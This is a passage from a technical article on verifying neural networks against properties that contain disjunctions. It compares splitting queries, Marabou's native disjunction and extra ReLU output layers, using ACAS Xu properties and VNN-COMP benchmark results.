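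Property 5 therefore becomes four tasks with one literal each, and property 3 becomes one task with four literals. The negation code rejects an "and" inside an "or", so the safe condition of property 8 has to be multiplied out before this step. In all these cases, CAISAR has already done the splitting, so Marabou receives only conjunctive queries and does not need to handle disjunction, though later versions may work differently.

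## Choosing between splitting, native disjunction and extra layers

A user can split a property into conjunctive queries, pass the "or" to a solver such as Marabou, or build the condition into the network by adding a few layers after the outputs. These layers calculate one number that shows whether the outputs satisfy the counterexample condition, so the verifier only has to bound that number.

| | Splitting | Native disjunction | Extra layers |
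|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | a conjunctive query per disjunct | one query with the "or" in it | a larger network and one comparison |
| Where the "or" goes | into separate queries | into case splits during the search | into extra neurons |
| Size for n clauses of w literals | up to wⁿ queries | n·w literals | about n·w + n ReLUs |
| Suitable tools | nearly all | Marabou and other SMT-style solvers | nearly all |
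| Main risk | too many queries | slow search on large networks | looser bounds |

### What a native solver gains by waiting

If a native solver splits on the disjunction first, each branch contains the network, the input box and the literals of one disjunct. This is the same conjunctive query that splitting the property beforehand would have produced. The solver reads the network and bounds the hidden neurons only once, but so does a bound-propagation verifier that puts all the disjuncts in one matrix. A native solver can therefore gain an advantage only by delaying the split or by ruling out disjuncts before it splits.

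A formula generalises the earlier example of 1,000 neuron-state combinations and three alternatives. If there are k disjuncts and a share p of the combinations is impossible whatever the output condition, delaying the split reduces the work by a factor of

k / (p + k(1 − p)).

| Impossible combinations | 3 disjuncts | 99 disjuncts | Limit for many disjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
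| 90% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 50 | 100 |

Real solvers close many branches early, so these numbers are only a guide. The factor can never exceed k, so with three disjuncts, delaying the split saves at most two thirds of the work. A faster bound calculation can easily save more. A bound-propagation verifier can also delay the split, by cutting the input box once for all the open queries.

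Refuting literals helps most when the query still has several clauses. With ten clauses of four literals each, refuting one literal removes a quarter of the 1,048,576 combinations. If the bounds refute two literals in every clause, only 1,024 combinations remain. A tool that has already written out a separate query for each combination would have to close the other combinations one by one. But once pruning has left only a few disjuncts, refuting one removes only one query, which a splitting verifier can close with the same bound.

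### Disjuncts, literals and network size

A splitting verifier can usually handle up to a few thousand disjuncts over one input box, because they share the same hidden-neuron ranges and fit in batches on a GPU. With millions of disjuncts, it's better to keep the clauses intact, either in a native solver or in extra layers.

Verifiers that bound literals separately may need many cuts to close a query with several literals. Marabou puts all the literals of a chosen disjunct into the same linear program, which is an advantage for disjuncts with many literals if the network is small enough for the linear program to be fast.

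Network size can determine which approach is practical. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) ran Marabou on a machine with 64 GB of memory, which was not enough for many problems with networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs and ImageNet. They therefore limited their comparison to three networks for handwritten digits, with about 500 to 1,500 ReLUs. For much larger networks, a verifier built on bound propagation is probably the only practical choice, whatever the property's logical structure.

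### What the competition results can and cannot show

Marabou was not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. PyRAT works by enclosing the set of possible outputs.

A year earlier, Marabou had come third of eight tools in the competition, with 751 points against 1,200 for α,β-CROWN (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). It solved 1,394 problems, compared with 2,285 for α,β-CROWN. Marabou ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor on a machine of equal cost. The organisers also counted 403 of Marabou's results as incorrect or as missing a counterexample, more than for any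 other tool. The ranking is a poor measure of the tools' reasoning, since NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in the wrong format.

Some of the 2025 benchmarks contain disjunctions. The table shows how many problems four of the tools solved when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Where the "or" occurs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
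|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186 problems) | properties 5 to 10 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
| NN4Sys (194) | region-condition pairs | 194 | 120 | 40 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 99 rival labels | 129 | 112 | 86 | not entered |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 199 rival labels | 175 | 153 | 103 | not entered |

ACAS Xu is of very little use for testing how tools handle disjunctions, because 180 of its 186 problems come from properties 1 to 4, which each need only one conjunctive query. The other six no longer distinguish between the best tools. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all solved properties 7 and 8 within the 116-second limit, although both were far harder for Reluplex.

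The differences on NN4Sys are much larger, but they have several possible causes. Only two of its twelve networks are learned indexes. The others have a more complicated structure, and nnenum may have failed on them because of their layers rather than the number of pairs. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed NN4Sys, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It filtered the two image benchmarks to remove the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

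These results reflect differences in hardware, supported layers, bound quality and counterexample search as well as disjunction handling. To isolate the effect of disjunction handling, someone would have to run one solver on the same properties twice, once with the disjunction intact and once with it split. Neither competition did this. Afzal and colleagues came closest by testing Marabou with two encodings of the same properties, but they compared native constraints with extra layers rather than with splitting.

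### One comparison instead of several

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example of extra layers. The counterexample condition for a network with three outputs is

y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃.

They add two neurons and a new output:

t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁), t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), z = t₁ + t₂.

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so z is positive exactly when at least one of the two literals is true. The verifier can then search for z > 0, so it doesn't need to handle the "or" itself.

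This encoding has two practical problems. If the property holds, z is 0 throughout the box, so a tool that replaces z > 0 with z ≥ 0 will return SAT for every network. And wherever both literals fail, z is flat, so a search that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. Taking the larger of the two differences avoids both problems and needs only one ReLU:

max(y₂ − y₁, y₂ − y₃) = y₂ − y₁ + ReLU(y₁ − y₃).

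This number is negative wherever both literals fail, and it shows how far the outputs are from a violation.

MathWorks uses the same identity, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), for the ACAS Xu properties that allow several advisories. Its networks select the advisory with the highest score. For property 8, one extra ReLU replaces the scores for clear of conflict and weak left with the larger of the two. The network then has four outputs, and the property becomes an ordinary robustness property, which requires the merged output to stay above the scores for weak right, strong left and strong right. For property 7, two extra ReLUs merge the scores for the three allowed advisories, and the merged output must stay above the other two.

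MathWorks found violations of both properties. Property 7 took longer, so the example raises the limit on rounds of box splitting from 150 to 500. Across all 186 problems, MathWorks proved 137, found 47 violations and reached the round limit on the other two. The best competition tools proved 139 and also found 47 violations, so the two unfinished problems probably have no counterexample.

### Which outputs to merge

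For property 8, the merged output gives the same three comparisons as the pruned expansion, without any expansion. For example, "weak right beats both allowed advisories" becomes "weak right beats the merged output".

The extra ReLU can even improve the bounds. To prove that the merged output stays above weak right, the verifier needs a lower bound on the merged output. The usual lower line for a ReLU, with a slope α between 0 and 1, gives

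max(y_COC, y_WL) ≥ (1 − α)·y_COC + α·y_WL.

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two allowed scores from the section on single conjunctive queries, with α as the weight. α-CROWN already tunes slopes like α, so the extra neuron lets a tool that would otherwise test the two literals separately use the weighted-sum method.

Merging the forbidden scores has the opposite effect. Suppose the allowed score is always 1.2 and the two forbidden scores are x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Checked separately, each forbidden score stays at least 0.2 below the allowed one, and linear bounds prove this exactly. If the user merges them, the verifier needs an upper bound on max(x₁, x₂), and the upper line of the ReLU gives

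max(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

The right-hand side reaches 1.5, so the bound on the difference falls from 0.2 to −0.3 and the proof fails.

It is therefore best to merge the literals that the query joins with "and" and to keep those joined with "or" as separate rows of the matrix. MathWorks's code does this for properties 7 and 8, merging the allowed advisories but not the forbidden ones.

Extra layers without ReLUs don't loosen the bounds, because the verifier doesn't have to relax them. In LinearizeNN, a benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025, the network's output has to stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that compares the output with the linear function. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems.

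### An encoding for nested conditions

Afzal and colleagues extend the idea to any combination of "and" and "or". For a query with n clauses whose literals have the form g ≤ 0, their construction uses a small constant η, which they set to 0.0001.

For each clause j, the first added layer calculates

vⱼ = ReLU(η − g₁) + ReLU(η − g₂) + …,

with one term for each literal in the clause. If any of the literals is true, vⱼ is at least η. If all of them fail by η or more, vⱼ is 0.

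The second layer combines the clauses:

y = ReLU(η(1 + 1/n) − v₁) + … + ReLU(η(1 + 1/n) − vₙ).

If every clause is true, each term is at most η/n, so y is at most η. If all the literals of some clause fail by η or more, that clause alone contributes η(1 + 1/n), which is more than η. So the property holds if the verifier can prove y > η on the whole box.

An UNSAT answer is reliable, but a SAT answer may come from an input that only nearly satisfies the literals. Afzal and colleagues show that the error is at most 2η for an "or" of "and"s, and say that a similar bound holds for an "and" of "or"s. They saw no such false counterexamples in their experiments, but it is easy to check whether a counterexample is real by replaying it on the original network.

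Three reasons have been given for avoiding disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and"s. The number of disjuncts can grow exponentially, the verifier cannot reuse results from one disjunct when checking another, and its code may need changes to handle the disjuncts. The growth is a serious problem for some properties. The other two reasons are weaker, because disjuncts over the same input box can share the ranges computed for hidden neurons, and competition tools already read DNF.

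### Where the extra neurons cost proofs

For the test with handwritten digits, Afzal and colleagues wrote each property both directly in Marabou's Python interface and as extra layers. Marabou did better with the layers, and α,β-CROWN with the layers did better still. The researchers attribute α,β-CROWN's lead to efficient methods such as gradient attacks and CROWN, but they don't explain why the layers helped Marabou. A likely reason is that Marabou's bound propagation and DeepSoI procedure are designed for activation functions such as ReLU, while an undecided disjunction contributes little to either.

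This result favours extra layers over native constraints on small networks, but the experiment did not include splitting. Another test suggests that splitting would sometimes have worked better.

They compared ordinary robustness with a more permissive property on 305 CIFAR-10 problems. Let a be the network's top label for the original image and b its second choice. The permissive property holds if a stays on top, or if a and b remain the top two in either order. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

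| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary robustness | 220 | 44 | 41 |
| permissive version | 157 | 28 | 120 |

Every network that satisfies ordinary robustness also satisfies the permissive version, so at least 220 of the permissive properties are true. α,β-CROWN proved only 157. For at least 63 problems, it proved ordinary robustness but failed to prove the weaker permissive property.

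Afzal and colleagues suggest that the "and" of "or"s in the permissive query makes it harder. But pruning would have removed this structure. With ten labels, the query has two clauses:

- some other label beats a (9 literals)
- one of the eight labels other than a and b beats a or b (16 literals)

They expand to 9 × 16 = 144 disjuncts, but the eight of the form "label c beats a", for each c other than a and b, are enough. If none of these eight labels beats a, then either a is on top, or b is on top and a is second, and both outcomes are allowed. Conversely, if one of the eight beats a, then a is not on top and the top two are not a and b.

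The pruned query therefore contains eight of the nine literals from ordinary robustness. Refuting all nine also proves the permissive property, so splitting would have kept all 220 proofs.

Elboher and colleagues write that the extra neurons are typically negligible compared with the size of the network. That is true here, since the construction needs 27 ReLUs (9 + 16 + 2) and the smallest CIFAR-10 network has more than 3,000. But even a few extra neurons can make a query harder if every bound has to pass through them. On the smaller networks for handwritten digits, the number of problems proved, out of 90, rose from 63 for ordinary robustness to 74 for the permissive version. α,β-CROWN can use an exact optimiser on networks of that size, which probably makes the looser relaxation less important.

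Another of their properties ignores wrong labels in which the network has little confidence. Confidence here means the probability that the softmax function calculates from the scores. For a threshold of 80%, they look for a wrong label whose score exceeds every other score by at least

δ = −ln(100/80 − 1) ≈ 1.39.

With ten labels, this is an "or" of nine disjuncts with nine literals each, so it is also easy to split. Proofs that use the approximation are sound, but counterexamples may be spurious. For example, if the other nine scores are equal, a wrong label that leads by 1.39 has a confidence of only 31%. Users should recalculate the confidence of every counterexample with the real softmax function.

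### Three worked choices

Splitting is the best choice for ACAS Xu property 8, which has three disjuncts of two literals each after pruning. A bound-propagation verifier can run an attack first, which may be enough because the property is violated. If the attack fails, the verifier can bound all six literals in one pass. If it tests literals separately and needs too many cuts, the user can merge the two allowed scores with one extra ReLU and bound three differences instead. Marabou could take the three disjuncts as one constraint, but delaying the split would reduce the work by a factor of three at most.

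For a learned index with a thousand region-condition pairs, the best approach is to make each interval of keys a separate box with its own two literals. The boxes can't share hidden ranges, but a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. With 64 boxes per batch, one pass takes 16 batches. Merging neighbouring pairs in groups of 50, as in the section on input regions, would reduce the thousand boxes to 20.

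A native solver would receive one disjunction with 2,000 alternatives, and its first bounds would cover the whole range of keys. Those bounds would be too wide to settle many alternatives, so the solver would have to split until each branch covered only a few keys. It would end up with nearly the same pieces as the splitting verifier.

Extra layers are the worst option. Each of the 2,000 alternatives has three literals, two for the key's limits and one for the position, so the encoding by Afzal and colleagues would need 6,000 + 2,000 = 8,000 ReLUs. The user would also have to carry the key to the end of the network, because the condition on the position depends on the key.

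For a property with ten clauses of four alternatives each, writing out all the disjuncts would be a mistake. It is better to try pruning after each clause first, which helps if the clauses compare the same scores.

If too many disjuncts remain, the next step is to bound all 40 literals in one pass, which finishes the proof if it refutes a whole clause. Otherwise, the choice depends on the network:

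- With up to about 1,500 ReLUs, Marabou can take the ten clauses as ten disjunction constraints. It can remove alternatives as the bounds improve, and it doesn't have to choose one from every clause before it splits on neurons.
- With a much larger network, extra layers are the better choice. They need 40 ReLUs for the literals and 10 for the clauses, and the user can keep a fast verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

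The verifier can split on the state of a neuron added in the larger network, which works much like a case split on a literal. The relaxation of the added neurons will probably be loose until the verifier has refuted every literal in some clause, so the search may still be long.

The SAT ReLU benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025 suggests that some verifiers could handle many disjunctions encoded in extra layers. It consists of 100 random logical formulas, each encoded as a small ReLU network, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses of three literals. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100, while PyRAT solved 59 and nnenum 44. These networks contain only the formula, though, and placing the formula on top of a trained network would make the search harder.

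It would be sensible to try both tools with a short time limit before starting a long run, and to replay any counterexample against the original ten clauses.
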